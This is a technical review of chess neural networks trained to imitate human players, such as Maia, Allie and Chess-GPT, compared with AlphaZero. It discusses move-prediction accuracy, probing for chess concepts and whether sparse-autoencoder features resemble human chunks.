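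During training, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the move the person played. If the person took on d5, the loss is 0.41. If the person took on c6, it is 1.41, and the training step raises the score of that capture in proportion to 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.67 and 0.09. To do this, it works back through the layers and adjusts every weight slightly. Monroe and colleagues repeated this for a million steps on fast online games from Lichess, which they resampled so that weak and strong players counted equally. They also trained the network to predict the result of the game, but gave that prediction much less influence on training.

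### Why a perfect model misses moves

Researchers usually report move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the network's most probable move is the one the person played. Even a perfect model would fall well short of 100 percent. Suppose that players at some rating choose move A 60 percent of the time and move B 40 percent of the time. If the network gives A probability p and B the rest, its average loss is

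−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.6. The best possible network therefore reproduces the split exactly. But its top choice is always A, so it matches only 60 percent of the moves. Two worse networks would match just as many:

| Probabilities of A and B | Moves matched | Average probability of the move played | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 60% | 52.0% | 0.673 |
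| 51% and 49% | 60% | 50.2% | 0.689 |
| 99% and 1% | 60% | 59.8% | 1.848 |

*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) reports both accuracy and the average probability that the network gives to the move played. The average probability reflects more of the prediction than accuracy does, but in the example the overconfident network scores higher on it than the perfect one. Of the three measures, only the loss ranks the network with the right probabilities above the others.

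Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy in predicting the moves of weak and intermediate players levels off at around 50 percent because their play is simple but inconsistent. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves are harder to work out, so better networks can still predict them more accurately. Maia-3's largest improvements over earlier networks were indeed at high ratings.

### From nine networks to one

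Before Maia, the usual way to make a chess program play at a human level was to weaken an engine. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) tested whether this made the program's moves more human. Versions of Stockfish limited to search depths from 1 to 15 matched 33 to 41 percent of human moves. Every version, even the weakest, matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves. Leela, a network trained by self-play, matched at most 46 percent.

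Maia is a set of nine networks, each trained on 12 million human games from one 100-point rating band between 1100 and 1900. The networks are convolutional, so each layer computes a square's new values from that square and its neighbours, and information about distant pieces spreads over several layers. Each network predicted moves most accurately for players at or near its own rating band, with peak accuracies of 51 to 53 percent. Letting the networks search ahead lowered their accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

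Maia's networks learned separately, so their predictions could change erratically from one rating to the next. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. Convolutional layers first turn the board into a set of maps, each with one number per square. Attention then moves information between whole maps, with weights that depend on the two ratings. Tang and colleagues also trained the network to output the legal moves, the type of piece that moved, any piece it captured and whether the move gave check. Some of what Maia-2 represents may therefore come from these labels rather than from people's choices of move, so a probe that finds captures or checks in its layers would be weak evidence that imitation alone teaches a network to represent them.

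Allie, the network in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), processes a game as a language model processes text, with moves in place of words and no board in its input. To choose sensible moves, it has to infer the position of the pieces from the moves so far. In an example from the published version (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the network receives ratings of 1753 and 1830, a time limit and the first three moves of a game. It predicts Black's reply, a thinking time of 2.34 seconds and a win for White. Zhang and colleagues took most of Allie's starting weights from GPT-2, a model trained on ordinary text, and then trained the network on 91 million games.

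Maia-3 returns to the board and makes each square a separate unit of attention. Chess squares can be closely related without being near each other, as a1 and h8 are for a bishop, so Monroe and colleagues added a component called geometric attention bias. In each attention head, the weight that square i gives square j depends on

qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + Bᵢⱼ, with B = c₁T₁ + c₂T₂ + … + c₁₂₈T₁₂₈.

The vectors q and k are computed by the head from the contents of the two squares. Each T is a learned 64-by-64 table of links between squares, shared across the whole network. The c's are mixing weights that each head computes from a summary of the entire position. In an endgame, a head can give more weight to links between squares a king's move apart. In a version with five million parameters, this bias raised accuracy to 55.4 percent, compared with 54.7 percent for a simpler way of encoding position.

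The table gives the accuracies on a common test set of 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. Zhang and colleagues left out the opening moves, which a network can easily memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

| System | Form of the input | Weights | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | Board | 92 million in nine networks | 51.6% |
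| Maia-2 | Board | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | Game record as text | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | Sequence of moves | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | Sequence of moves | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest main version | Current and seven earlier boards | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | Current and seven earlier boards | 79 million | 57.1% |

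The differences don't isolate the effect of the design. Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on slower games than those in this test, and it led the best Maia network by almost two points on Maia's own test set, compared with 0.4 here. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg included each player's last six moves in Maia's input and credited them with about three points, but Monroe and colleagues list Maia as using no move history. If the comparison left this history out, 51.6 percent understates what Maia can do.

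### Thinking times, resignations and earlier moves

Allie also imitates how long people think and when they resign. Its predicted thinking times correlate with people's actual times at r = 0.697, so they account for about half of the variation. The predictions tend to be too short, probably because most moves in blitz games take less than five seconds. Allie resigns in 86 percent of the positions where the person resigned and in 0.1 percent of those where the person played on.

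This match in timing is little evidence of how the network chooses a move. Without search, Allie does the same amount of computation whether it predicts a thinking time of one second or twenty. A long predicted time means that people tend to think for a long time in such positions.

Earlier positions help to predict a player's next move, even though under the rules of chess most of them don't affect which move is best. In the five-million-weight version of Maia-3, adding the seven preceding positions raised accuracy from 54.0 to 55.4 percent, and extending the history to 31 positions didn't raise it further. The gain was largest for weak players. Monroe and colleagues think that the history mainly provides information about who is playing. For example, a sloppy sequence of moves suggests that another inaccurate move is likely. If so, some of Maia-3's activations represent the player rather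 than the position. De Groot's players had no such information, so a fair comparison with them would use a network without history.

Knowing how much time players have left also helps a network predict their moves. In *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) trained a network on slower games, with the last 20 moves and the players' remaining time as inputs. Adding the move history raised accuracy on Otter's own test set from 47.6 to 52.9 percent, and adding the time information raised it to 55.2 percent. The gain from time information appeared in every rating band. Maia-3's input doesn't include the clock, so its predictions can only average over players who are hurrying and players who are not.

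### What the training objective leaves open

The loss depends on a network's activations only through the probabilities that come out at the end. Two networks with the same probabilities in every position have the same loss, whatever happens inside them. A small piece of algebra shows how easily the units can change. Suppose a layer's activations z feed into a linear step with weights W. For any invertible matrix M,

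(WM⁻¹)(Mz) = Wz.

A network with activations Mz and weights WM⁻¹ therefore produces exactly the same scores. Its activations contain the same information, but one that responded to a castled king might now respond to a mixture of a castled king, a loose bishop and an open file. In practice, training reaches some mixtures more easily than others, but the loss is no lower for the one that resembles a player's chunks.

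Evidently, a network can predict human moves well even if only part of it learned from human games. Siu and Istead froze the weights of a strong Leela network and trained an additional branch on human games. This branch adjusts the frozen network's activations according to a written description of the players and the game. The combined system is competitive with dedicated imitation networks at predicting human moves. The new branch has its own attention layers, so it may have learned some human-like representations.

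Much of a network's accuracy at predicting human moves doesn't depend on human training data, because people often play good moves. For players rated about 1900, the strongest Leela network that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested matched 46.0 percent of moves, and the best Maia network matched 52.9 percent. The difference of about seven points is a better measure of what imitation adds than the 52.9 percent. But a network could gain those points by learning people's habits without learning how they perceive the board.

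The human data also don't show how players chose their moves. If players split 60 to 40 between two moves, 60 percent of them may always see a tactic that the rest never see, every player may see it 60 percent of the time, or everyone may see it but some misjudge the resulting position. The network's training target is the same in all three cases. Euwe and Weinstein had different reasons for the same capture, but their choices would have supplied the same training example. A network can also make a beginner's mistake while encoding the information a beginner would miss, as the probes of Jiao and colleagues suggest for Maia-2.

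### Human limits that the networks lack

Chunks help a player partly because several pieces can share one of the few places in short-term memory. The largest Maia-3 has no comparable shortage, since every layer has 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 65,536 in all. Representing a king and its pawns as one unit would therefore help it less. Its limited number of weights may still favour something like chunks, because learning a common pattern once takes fewer weights than learning every position that contains it.

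Players also move their eyes around the board, while Maia-3 receives every square at once with equal precision. *Matilda* (2026), which describes a search system built on Maia-3, uses the geometric attention bias as a signal of where a player's attention concentrates. But Maia-3 was not trained on eye movements, so this use assumes that the bias matches human attention, which only a comparison with players' gaze could test. A network can also attend strongly to many squares at once.

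A player's knowledge also comes from one history of games, lessons and favourite openings. Someone who played ten games a day for ten years would play about 36,500 games. Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on 169 million games, more than 4,000 times as many, played by many different people. People also learn simple patterns before the more advanced ones that build on them, whereas McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg shuffled positions from different games before training on them. An imitation network may therefore learn a combination of openings that no single player has studied, and the average play it learns may not match any individual's.

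Researchers can adjust a network to imitate one player, with mixed results. *Matilda* cites earlier work in which training Maia further on one player's games added four to five points of accuracy. The method needed at least 5,000 games per player and was ineffective with about 1,000. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), a similar adjustment of Maia-2 improved average accuracy by only 0.5 percent. Even a large gain would show only that the network had learned the player's preferences, not that it had learned them in the same order as the player.

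### Whether predicting errors requires modelling their causes

A serious argument for human-like representations is that a network trained on human games has to predict mistakes as well as good moves. A self-play network can find good moves without any information about people. To predict which mistake a person rated 1500 will make, however, a network has to detect what makes the right move hard to find or the wrong one tempting. If the cause lies in how people perceive the board, the most efficient way to predict many different mistakes might be to reproduce some of that perception.

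Human mistakes are partly predictable from the position. Maia predicted human moves better than Leela did at almost every level of move quality, including blunders. Maia-2 improved on Maia, and its advantage in the probability it assigned to the move played was largest when that move was an error or blunder. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained separate networks to predict whether a player was about to blunder, on a test where guessing would be right half the time. The best one was right 67.7 percent of the time from the board alone, and 71.7 percent with information such as ratings, remaining time and an engine's evaluation. For positions that many people had faced, another network predicted with 76.9 percent accuracy whether more than a tenth of those people had blundered.

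When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried to use the Maia networks, which were trained to predict human moves, to predict human mistakes, networks trained directly on mistakes did far better.

Tarun Kumar S found that Otter underpredicts blunders and argues that they are too rare to affect the loss much. This is only part of the explanation. A network minimizes its loss by giving a 5 percent probability to a blunder that 5 percent of players make, but that blunder will still almost never be its top choice. Checking whether a network underestimates mistakes requires comparing the probabilities it gives them with how often people make them.

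Even accurate probabilities don't show that a network has learned why people make a mistake, because it can predict the mistake from something that merely accompanies the cause. Black's mistaken queen move to b6 in the 1936 game attacked the pawns on b2 and d4 but stopped guarding the bishop on e7. One network might predict this move because it has learned that people overlook what a piece was guarding when they move it. Another might have learned only that queens often go to b6 in such positions. Their predictions could be almost identical in ordinary games, but would differ in a position where the queen gains nothing by going to b6 and a different tempting move leaves the bishop unguarded. The first network should give that move a high probability, while nothing the second has learned would make the move more likely.

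## Chess concepts that can be read from the networks

We can't distinguish two such networks by their predictions in ordinary games, but we might by their activations. If a probe can read from the first network's layers that the queen has stopped guarding the bishop on e7, and no probe can read this from the second's, the two networks represent the position differently even when they predict the same move. Researchers have trained hundreds of probes on chess networks, mostly for concepts from chess books and engines, and the results for AlphaZero serve as the baseline.

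### A network that never saw a human game

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. The concept "the side to move has both its bishops" is either 1 or 0, while mobility, a score for how freely the pieces can move, takes many values. They used the parts of Stockfish 8's scoring function as concepts and added 116 of their own, including forks, pins, contested files and details of pawn structure.

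For each concept, McGrath and colleagues trained probes on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000. The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of human games. The team repeated the process for each of AlphaZero's 20 blocks (two convolutional layers each) and for many saved versions of the network, from its random starting weights to its millionth training step. The scores therefore show where in the network and when in training a concept becomes readable.

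For concepts with many values, the score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c is the true value for a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average of the true values. If three positions have mobility scores of 0, 2 and 4 and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 3, the squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average add up to 8, so r² is 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescale accuracy to 2 × accuracy − 1. Guessing then scores 0, and a probe that is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.8.

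The untrained network served as a control, along with the raw input and random targets. Even random weights turn AlphaZero's 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 activations, and a probe might by chance read more from the activations simply because there are more of them.

Most concepts were hard to read from the input, or from the network before about training step 32,000. Probe scores then rose quickly. In the trained network, they rose over roughly the first ten blocks and then levelled off. From step 64,000 on, a probe on block ten could predict Stockfish's total score for a position with an r² above 0.75. However, whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move kept getting easier to read up to the last block. A second training run from different random weights gave similar results.

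Probes did badly on several facts about pawns, such as how many stand on squares of the bishop's colour. McGrath and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to the probes themselves, because keeping track of many pawns at once increases the penalty on the probes' weights.

The depth at which a concept appears also depends on the network's design. Each convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares, so part of the rise over the first ten blocks may reflect the number of blocks needed to connect distant squares rather than the difficulty of the concept.

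To find patterns that they had not thought to look for, McGrath and colleagues broke the activations down by non-negative matrix factorisation:

Z ≈ ΩF.

Each row of Z holds the 256 activations for one square in one position. F holds 36 recurring patterns, and Ω records the non-negative amount of each pattern in every square. Plotting one column of Ω on a board shows where the corresponding pattern is strong. One pattern in the first block marked squares that the player's pieces could reach diagonally, but only up to three squares away, as expected from the convolutions. A pattern in the third block tracked how many enemy pieces could move to each square. The 20 blocks yielded 720 patterns, and most of those in the later blocks remain unexplained. The explained ones mostly concern moves and attacks, which follow from the rules and which any player has to work out.

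The probes don't show whether AlphaZero's evaluation depends on these concepts. McGrath and colleagues examined this by trying to predict the evaluation v that the network gives a position from the concepts alone:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ + b).

When the c's were the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights settled near the textbook piece values by about step 128,000. When the c's were broader concepts, material gained weight early, while king safety, mobility and threats gained weight mainly after step 32,000. This is still a correlation, but it connects the concepts to the network's output.

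Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, compared games between saved versions of the network before seeing these results. The version from step 16,000 lost all 100 games against the version from step 32,000, which Kramnik attributed to how crudely it valued the pieces. He thought later versions differed mainly in how well they evaluated attacks on the king. Human beginners also learn the values of the pieces early, so some of the order in which people learn chess may come from the game itself.

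Stockfish's concepts differ somewhat from human ones. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In all 12 of those where the probe overrated White, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search plays exchanges out before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. The two programs divide the work between search and evaluation differently, and a human master may divide it in yet another way.

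### Openings in self-play and in human history

AlphaZero's taste in openings developed quite differently from that of human players. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of White's first moves by their entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each move. An entropy of H bits is as much variety as 2ᴴ equally likely moves would provide. AlphaZero began at 4.32 bits, which corresponds to all 20 legal first moves, and ended at an average of 2.86 bits, or about seven moves. Recorded human games went the other way. In those from 1400 to 1800, White nearly always advanced the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy was 0.33 bits, or 1.3 moves. By the end of the twentieth century, top players had reached 1.87 bits, or 3.7 moves.

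The two histories are not closely comparable. The human record combines many fairly strong players over five centuries, and only 135 of its games date from before 1800. AlphaZero's record covers one player from its first random moves, and its training adds noise to keep its games varied.

Differences between training runs are more informative. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, a knight move to f6 and a pawn move to a6, which many experts consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times through self-play. Two of the networks gave the knight move about 90 percent probability, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. Chance apparently determines which of two equally good moves a self-play network prefers, whereas an imitation network has to learn which one people favour. Such preferences are therefore more useful than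 concepts such as king safety for detecting the influence of human data.

### Networks trained on human moves

*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* applies the probing methods developed for superhuman networks to networks that imitate players of various strengths. Probes could read human chess concepts from these networks too, and many were easier to read from those that imitate stronger players. Simple concepts were most readable in early layers, and complex ones emerged in later layers.

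AlphaZero, which trained by self-play, shows a similar progression. Checks become readable over its first blocks, and mate threats keep getting clearer until the last. So neither the presence of these concepts nor their order through the layers is evidence of learning from people. The study proposes that imitation networks can be used to form hypotheses about the information people use. This is possible, but for any concept that AlphaZero also represents, a self-play network would have led to the same hypothesis.

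The results cannot be compared exactly because researchers score their probes differently. Jiao and colleagues probed Maia-2 for 172 yes-or-no concepts, including control of squares, the safety of the queen and tactical patterns. Tang and colleagues had already probed it at points before and after the attention layers that bring in the players' ratings. They scored yes-or-no probes by macro F1, which averages a probe's performance on the "yes" cases and the "no" cases, and they kept the concepts at their natural frequencies in the test positions. If a concept is present in 5 percent of positions, a probe that always answers no has an accuracy of 95 percent and a macro F1 of 0.49, but it scores 0 on the balanced scale of McGrath and colleagues.

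Maia-2 receives the board as input, so finding the pieces in its activations would be no surprise. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) studies a harder case, a network called Chess-GPT that receives only the text of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. Karvonen trained 8-layer and 16-layer versions from random weights on 16 million human games. The 16-layer version produced legal moves 99.8 percent of the time.

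Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square to classify it as empty or as holding one of the twelve kinds of piece. The best probes on the 16-layer network classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly, which is about one mistake in every four boards. Probes on an untrained network classified 74.7 percent correctly, making about 16 mistakes per board. That is still well above chance, presumably because many squares are usually empty or hold the same piece for much of the game.

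Karvonen also tested whether the network uses this information. The intervention adds a vector to the activations x:

x′ = x + αp,

where p is a direction taken from the probe and α sets the strength. For example, if the network was about to move a pawn from c2, Karvonen subtracted the direction for "my pawn on c2" and left the text of the game unchanged. The network should then choose moves that would be legal if the pawn were gone. Without the intervention, 40.5 percent of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on the altered board, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. With the intervention, 92.0 percent were legal. The edit also blurred the network's representation of other pawns, so it was not entirely clean.

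The board representation evidently influences the network's moves, but it doesn't have to come from human play. Karvonen's experiment builds on work by Li and colleagues, who trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello. Their network learned to represent the board even when trained on randomly generated games, in which neither side was trying to win. Keeping track of the pieces helps a network predict which moves are legal, even when the moves are chosen at random.

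Chess-GPT also represents how strong the players are. A probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent on an untrained network. When Karvonen added a direction for high skill to the 16-layer network's activations, its win rate against the weakest setting of Stockfish rose only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent, but subtracting the direction cut it to 11.9 percent. (The effect was larger in games that began with random moves.)

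Among the probe results, the estimate of player skill is the clearest candidate for something the network learned because people played the games. In self-play, a network's opponent is about as strong as it is, so estimating skill would be of little use. But Chess-GPT needed games by players of different strengths, not necessarily human ones. Games between early and late versions of AlphaZero might teach a network the same thing. In any case, the estimate concerns the players, so it is little help in determining whether the network groups pieces as a master does.

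### Whether deep layers become alien

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* reaches a more dramatic conclusion about Ruoss and colleagues' engine-trained transformer. Lomasov and colleagues probed it for six strategic concepts from a published test suite: open files and diagonals, knight outposts, control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, pawn advances on the queenside, and pawn advances on the kingside. An outpost is an advanced square where enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away.

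Lomasov and colleagues compared three kinds of probe for chess concepts at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of an 18-layer network. On standard chess positions, a linear probe that used as few activations as possible reached 77 to 86 percent accuracy, an ordinary linear probe 71 to 82 percent, and a small neural network only 57 to 67 percent. Accuracy was highest in the early layers and typically fell to between 50 and 65 percent by layer 15. They conclude that the early layers process a position much as people do, while the later ones shift towards "alien" representations that win games.

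The decline is probably real, but it doesn't show that stronger play requires less humanlike representations. The layers are successive steps in a single calculation, and layer 2 doesn't choose moves, so it can't be treated as a weaker player than layer 15. Testing whether representations become less humanlike as play improves would require comparing weaker and stronger networks, or earlier and later stages of training.

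Information about the position also becomes harder to read in the later layers of networks that were not taught by an engine. McGrath and colleagues found that Stockfish's scores for threats and material balance became much less readable in AlphaZero's later blocks. They suggest that the network either uses such information and then discards it, or stores it in a form that linear probes can't read. In networks trained to imitate people, simple concepts are also most readable in the early layers, and Chess-GPT's board is most readable at layer 12 of 16. The decline is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped thinking like a person. A simpler explanation is that the last layers of any chess network have to prepare an output and no longer need many facts about the position in their original form.

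A linear probe can also get worse at reading information that the network still holds. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) showed this in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*. They trained a network to compress a description of the board from 768 numbers to 32 and then rebuild the original. The rebuilt version was almost perfect, so the 32 numbers must have contained nearly everything. Yet as training went on, a linear probe became worse at detecting from them whether White had a queen. A neural probe didn't have this problem. Such extreme compression is artificial, and the network that Lomasov and colleagues studied has far more room, so the experiment shows only a possible cause, not the actual one.

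Lomasov and colleagues' neural probe also declined with depth, but this does little to answer the objection, because the probe probably had too little training data. It did worse than the linear probes throughout, although it could combine activations in more complicated ways and read all 79 tokens (the units into which the network divides its input). A fifth of the test suite's 1,500 positions were held out for testing, which left at most 1,200 for training. The neural probe receives 79 × 1,024 = 80,896 numbers for each position, so it can easily learn chance patterns in those examples. Even a linear probe with 1,024 weights can fit almost any arbitrary labelling of 1,200 positions. Pálsson and Björnsson used a million positions so that their more complex probes would have enough data.

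The high scores in the early layers may also reflect what the input contains rather than a human-like grasp of strategy. The network's input consists of a position and a move, and Lomasov and colleagues recorded its activations for the move it chose. Three of their six concepts describe kinds of pawn play. If the chosen move advances a pawn from f4 to f5, a probe might detect "advance of the f, g or h pawn" from the move itself. This would be easiest in the early layers, which are still close to the input. Later layers have to turn the move into an evaluation and may not preserve it. Probes on the raw input and on an untrained network could test this explanation, but the main results don't include them.

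Even a well-measured decline would not show whether the concept had stopped mattering. In a second experiment, Pálsson and Björnsson retrained Stockfish's evaluation network several times, each time removing positions that displayed one concept, and measured how much weaker the engine became. It lost about 22 Elo points without examples in which only one side had a pair of bishops, and 10 without the corresponding examples for knights, although probes had read the two concepts from the normal network about equally well. Across six concepts, linear-probe accuracy correlated with the loss in strength at 0.69. The difference in a neural probe's accuracy between the normal and retrained networks correlated with it more strongly, at 0.92. Six concepts are too few for precise estimates, but the results for bishops and knights alone show that a probe's accuracy is an unreliable measure of a concept's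 importance.

Pálsson and Björnsson trained Stockfish's network on positions generated by Leela Chess Zero, not on human games. Probes still found familiar chess concepts, including which side had the bishop pair. In an earlier study, *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), the same researchers found that Stockfish's network could detect some threats without searching ahead.

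### Concepts that AlphaZero could teach grandmasters

Probes for known concepts can't reveal other concepts a network has. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues searched for concepts without naming them in advance. They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and others it rates lower. The researchers looked for a short list of weights that made the weighted sum of the network's activations higher at every step of the preferred line than at the same step of the worse ones. They treated each such list as a candidate for the idea behind the plan. For plans meant to prevent something, they reversed the comparison.

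Fewer than 2 percent of the candidate concepts passed Schut and colleagues' two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version on positions displaying the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. The second filter kept a concept only if AlphaZero's activations on its own games accounted for it better than its activations on human games did, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates.

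The evidence that the surviving concepts are new to people is indirect. AlphaZero's layer 19 activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for positions from its own games and in 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. This shows that the two sets of games differ, but not that grandmasters are unaware of the concepts. A grandmaster may know an idea that seldom appears in recorded games, for instance because opponents avoid it.

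Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward, and all four improved. By concept, performance rose for eight of the thirteen, stayed the same for three and fell for two. No comparison group studied other difficult positions, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and present the result as a proof of concept.

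One puzzle illustrates how hard it is to say what was new. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, inviting Black to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

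Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea in chess. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, argues that the grandmasters may have known the concepts but missed a critical move while calculating. The study can't rule this out because it scored only whether they found AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues also suggest that people learn which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero applies them more freely. On either account, the players and the network could share most of their concepts but use them in different positions.

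An imitation network is less likely to learn such plans, because the people it imitates rarely play them. Schut and colleagues' weights apply only to AlphaZero's activations, so they can't be used to probe Maia-3. But researchers could train Maia-3 on the same examples used to teach the earlier version of AlphaZero and measure how quickly it learns. If it needed more examples than a self-play network of similar strength, training on human games would have failed to give it something that self-play provides.

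### What human games add

Almost all the human concepts that probes have found in chess networks so far could come from the game itself rather than from human play. AlphaZero represents material, mobility, king safety and mate threats, although it learned without human examples. Networks trained on human moves show the same kinds of concepts in a similar order. The main exception is Chess-GPT's estimate of players' skill.

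This conclusion partly reflects the choice of concepts, since researchers mostly probe for things that help any player win. Human influence should be easier to detect in concepts that shape people's choices without improving them, such as how familiar a checkmate is. A probe could test whether activations distinguish mates that people usually find from equally short ones that they usually miss. If the probe succeeded on an imitation network and failed on a self-play network, the difference would probably come from training on human games.

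Existing studies can't make this comparison because too many things differ between them besides the training.

| Network | Trained on | Design | Concepts probed | Data for the probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Its own games | Convolutional, 20 blocks | Parts of Stockfish's score and 116 others | About 50,000 to 100,000 positions per concept |
| Chess-GPT | Text of human games | Transformer reading characters, 8 or 16 layers | Piece on each square, players' skill | 10,000 games |
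| Ruoss and colleagues' network | Stockfish's evaluations | Transformer reading a position and a move, 18 layers | Six strategic themes | At most 1,200 standard positions |
| Stockfish's evaluation network | Positions generated by Leela | A few layers, split by stage of the game | Mainly combinations of pieces, such as the bishop pair | A sample of one million positions |

The missing control is a comparison of two networks with the same architecture, one trained on human games and the other on self-play games, using the same probes. Monroe and colleagues have already built most of what this requires. Their Chessformer architecture is used in both Maia-3, which is trained on human games, and Leela Chess Zero, which is trained on self-play. A fair test would use networks of equal size with the same inputs, which means leaving out the player ratings that Maia-3 takes as input. It would also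 need several training runs of each kind, since AlphaZero's runs differed even in how they played the Ruy Lopez. Both kinds of network would be probed on positions from human and self-play games.

Differences in playing strength would still complicate the comparison. A self-play network usually becomes much stronger than one that imitates people, so a concept might be clearer in it only because it plays better. Researchers could instead use a version saved earlier in its training, when it was about as strong as the imitation network. They could also train a third network on positions from human games, with an engine's choice of move as the right answer, to separate the effect of the positions people reach from the effect of the moves they choose. The positions would explain the difference between the first two networks if the third resembled the imitation network, and the moves would explain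 it if the third resembled the self-play network.

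## Whether the networks' features behave like chunks

Even that comparison would cover only concepts that researchers had picked beforehand. Chase and Simon, by contrast, inferred their master's chunks from how the master rebuilt positions. The closest equivalent for a network is to find features with a sparse autoencoder or transcoder and then work out what each one responds to.

### Several pieces in one feature

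In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained hundreds of sparse autoencoders on the eight-layer version of Chess-GPT, which reads games as text, and hundreds more on the Othello network that had learned from random games. Each autoencoder turned the 512 activations after the sixth layer into 4,096 or 8,192 features.

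To see what the features stood for, the team wrote programs that check roughly 1,000 yes-or-no properties of a board. For chess, 768 of these ask whether a given kind of piece stands on a given square, and about 140 concern play, such as whether there is a pin or which squares the opponent attacks. The other 128 are for Othello. The score for how well a feature matches a property is

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

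Precision, P, is how often the property holds when the feature is active. Recall, R, is how often the feature is active when the property holds.

Coverage is the average F1 score of the best single feature for each property. Reconstruction combines all the features that are at least 95 percent precise for some property. Whenever one of these features is active, its property is taken to hold, and the resulting board is scored on a separate set of games.

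A feature that represents a chunk would score badly on coverage and well on reconstruction. Suppose a feature is active exactly when White has a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3. If 10 percent of positions have both pieces there and 40 percent have the knight on f3, then as a detector of the knight the feature has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. It still helps reconstruct the board, because it gives the location of two pieces whenever it is active.

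| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Features of a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are the best scores for the locations of pieces. Reconstruction is much higher than coverage in both games, and Karvonen and colleagues explain the chess result by the many features that detect combinations of pieces. The pawn on e4 with the knight on f3 is their own example. (A second set of chess figures in the paper is lower, at 0.41 and 0.67, but shows the same gap.)

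Karvonen examined one feature of this kind more closely. In 98 percent of the positions where it was active at all, White had a knight on f3, and in 79 percent Black had a bishop on g4. When its activation was above half its maximum, the bishop was there 98 percent of the time. A bishop on g4 attacks a knight on f3, and the two often face each other in the opening, so a player might well store them together.

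The features matched tactics less well, with a best F1 of 0.38 for forks and 0.33 for pins. Even the score for pins overstates the match, because the best feature from the network with random weights reached 0.25. A detector that is always on would also score 0.25 for anything present in one position out of seven, because it has perfect recall. Linear probes scored only 0.68 for forks and 0.67 for pins, so this layer may not represent either tactic clearly in the first place.

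### How an autoencoder can create a chunk

An autoencoder can produce combined features from a network that has no chunks, so these features are weaker evidence for chunks than they seem. Suppose a network represents a pawn on e4 as a direction a in its activations and a knight on f3 as a perpendicular direction b. Both have length 1, and a position with both pieces is represented as just a + b. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction needs two active features to rebuild this sum, with a total strength of 2. A single feature that points along a + b rebuilds it equally well with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training penalises total strength, so an autoencoder with spare capacity will tend to add the combined feature if the two pieces often appear together. The feature then reflects how often the pieces occur together, and the network may not treat the pair differently from the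 two pieces separately.

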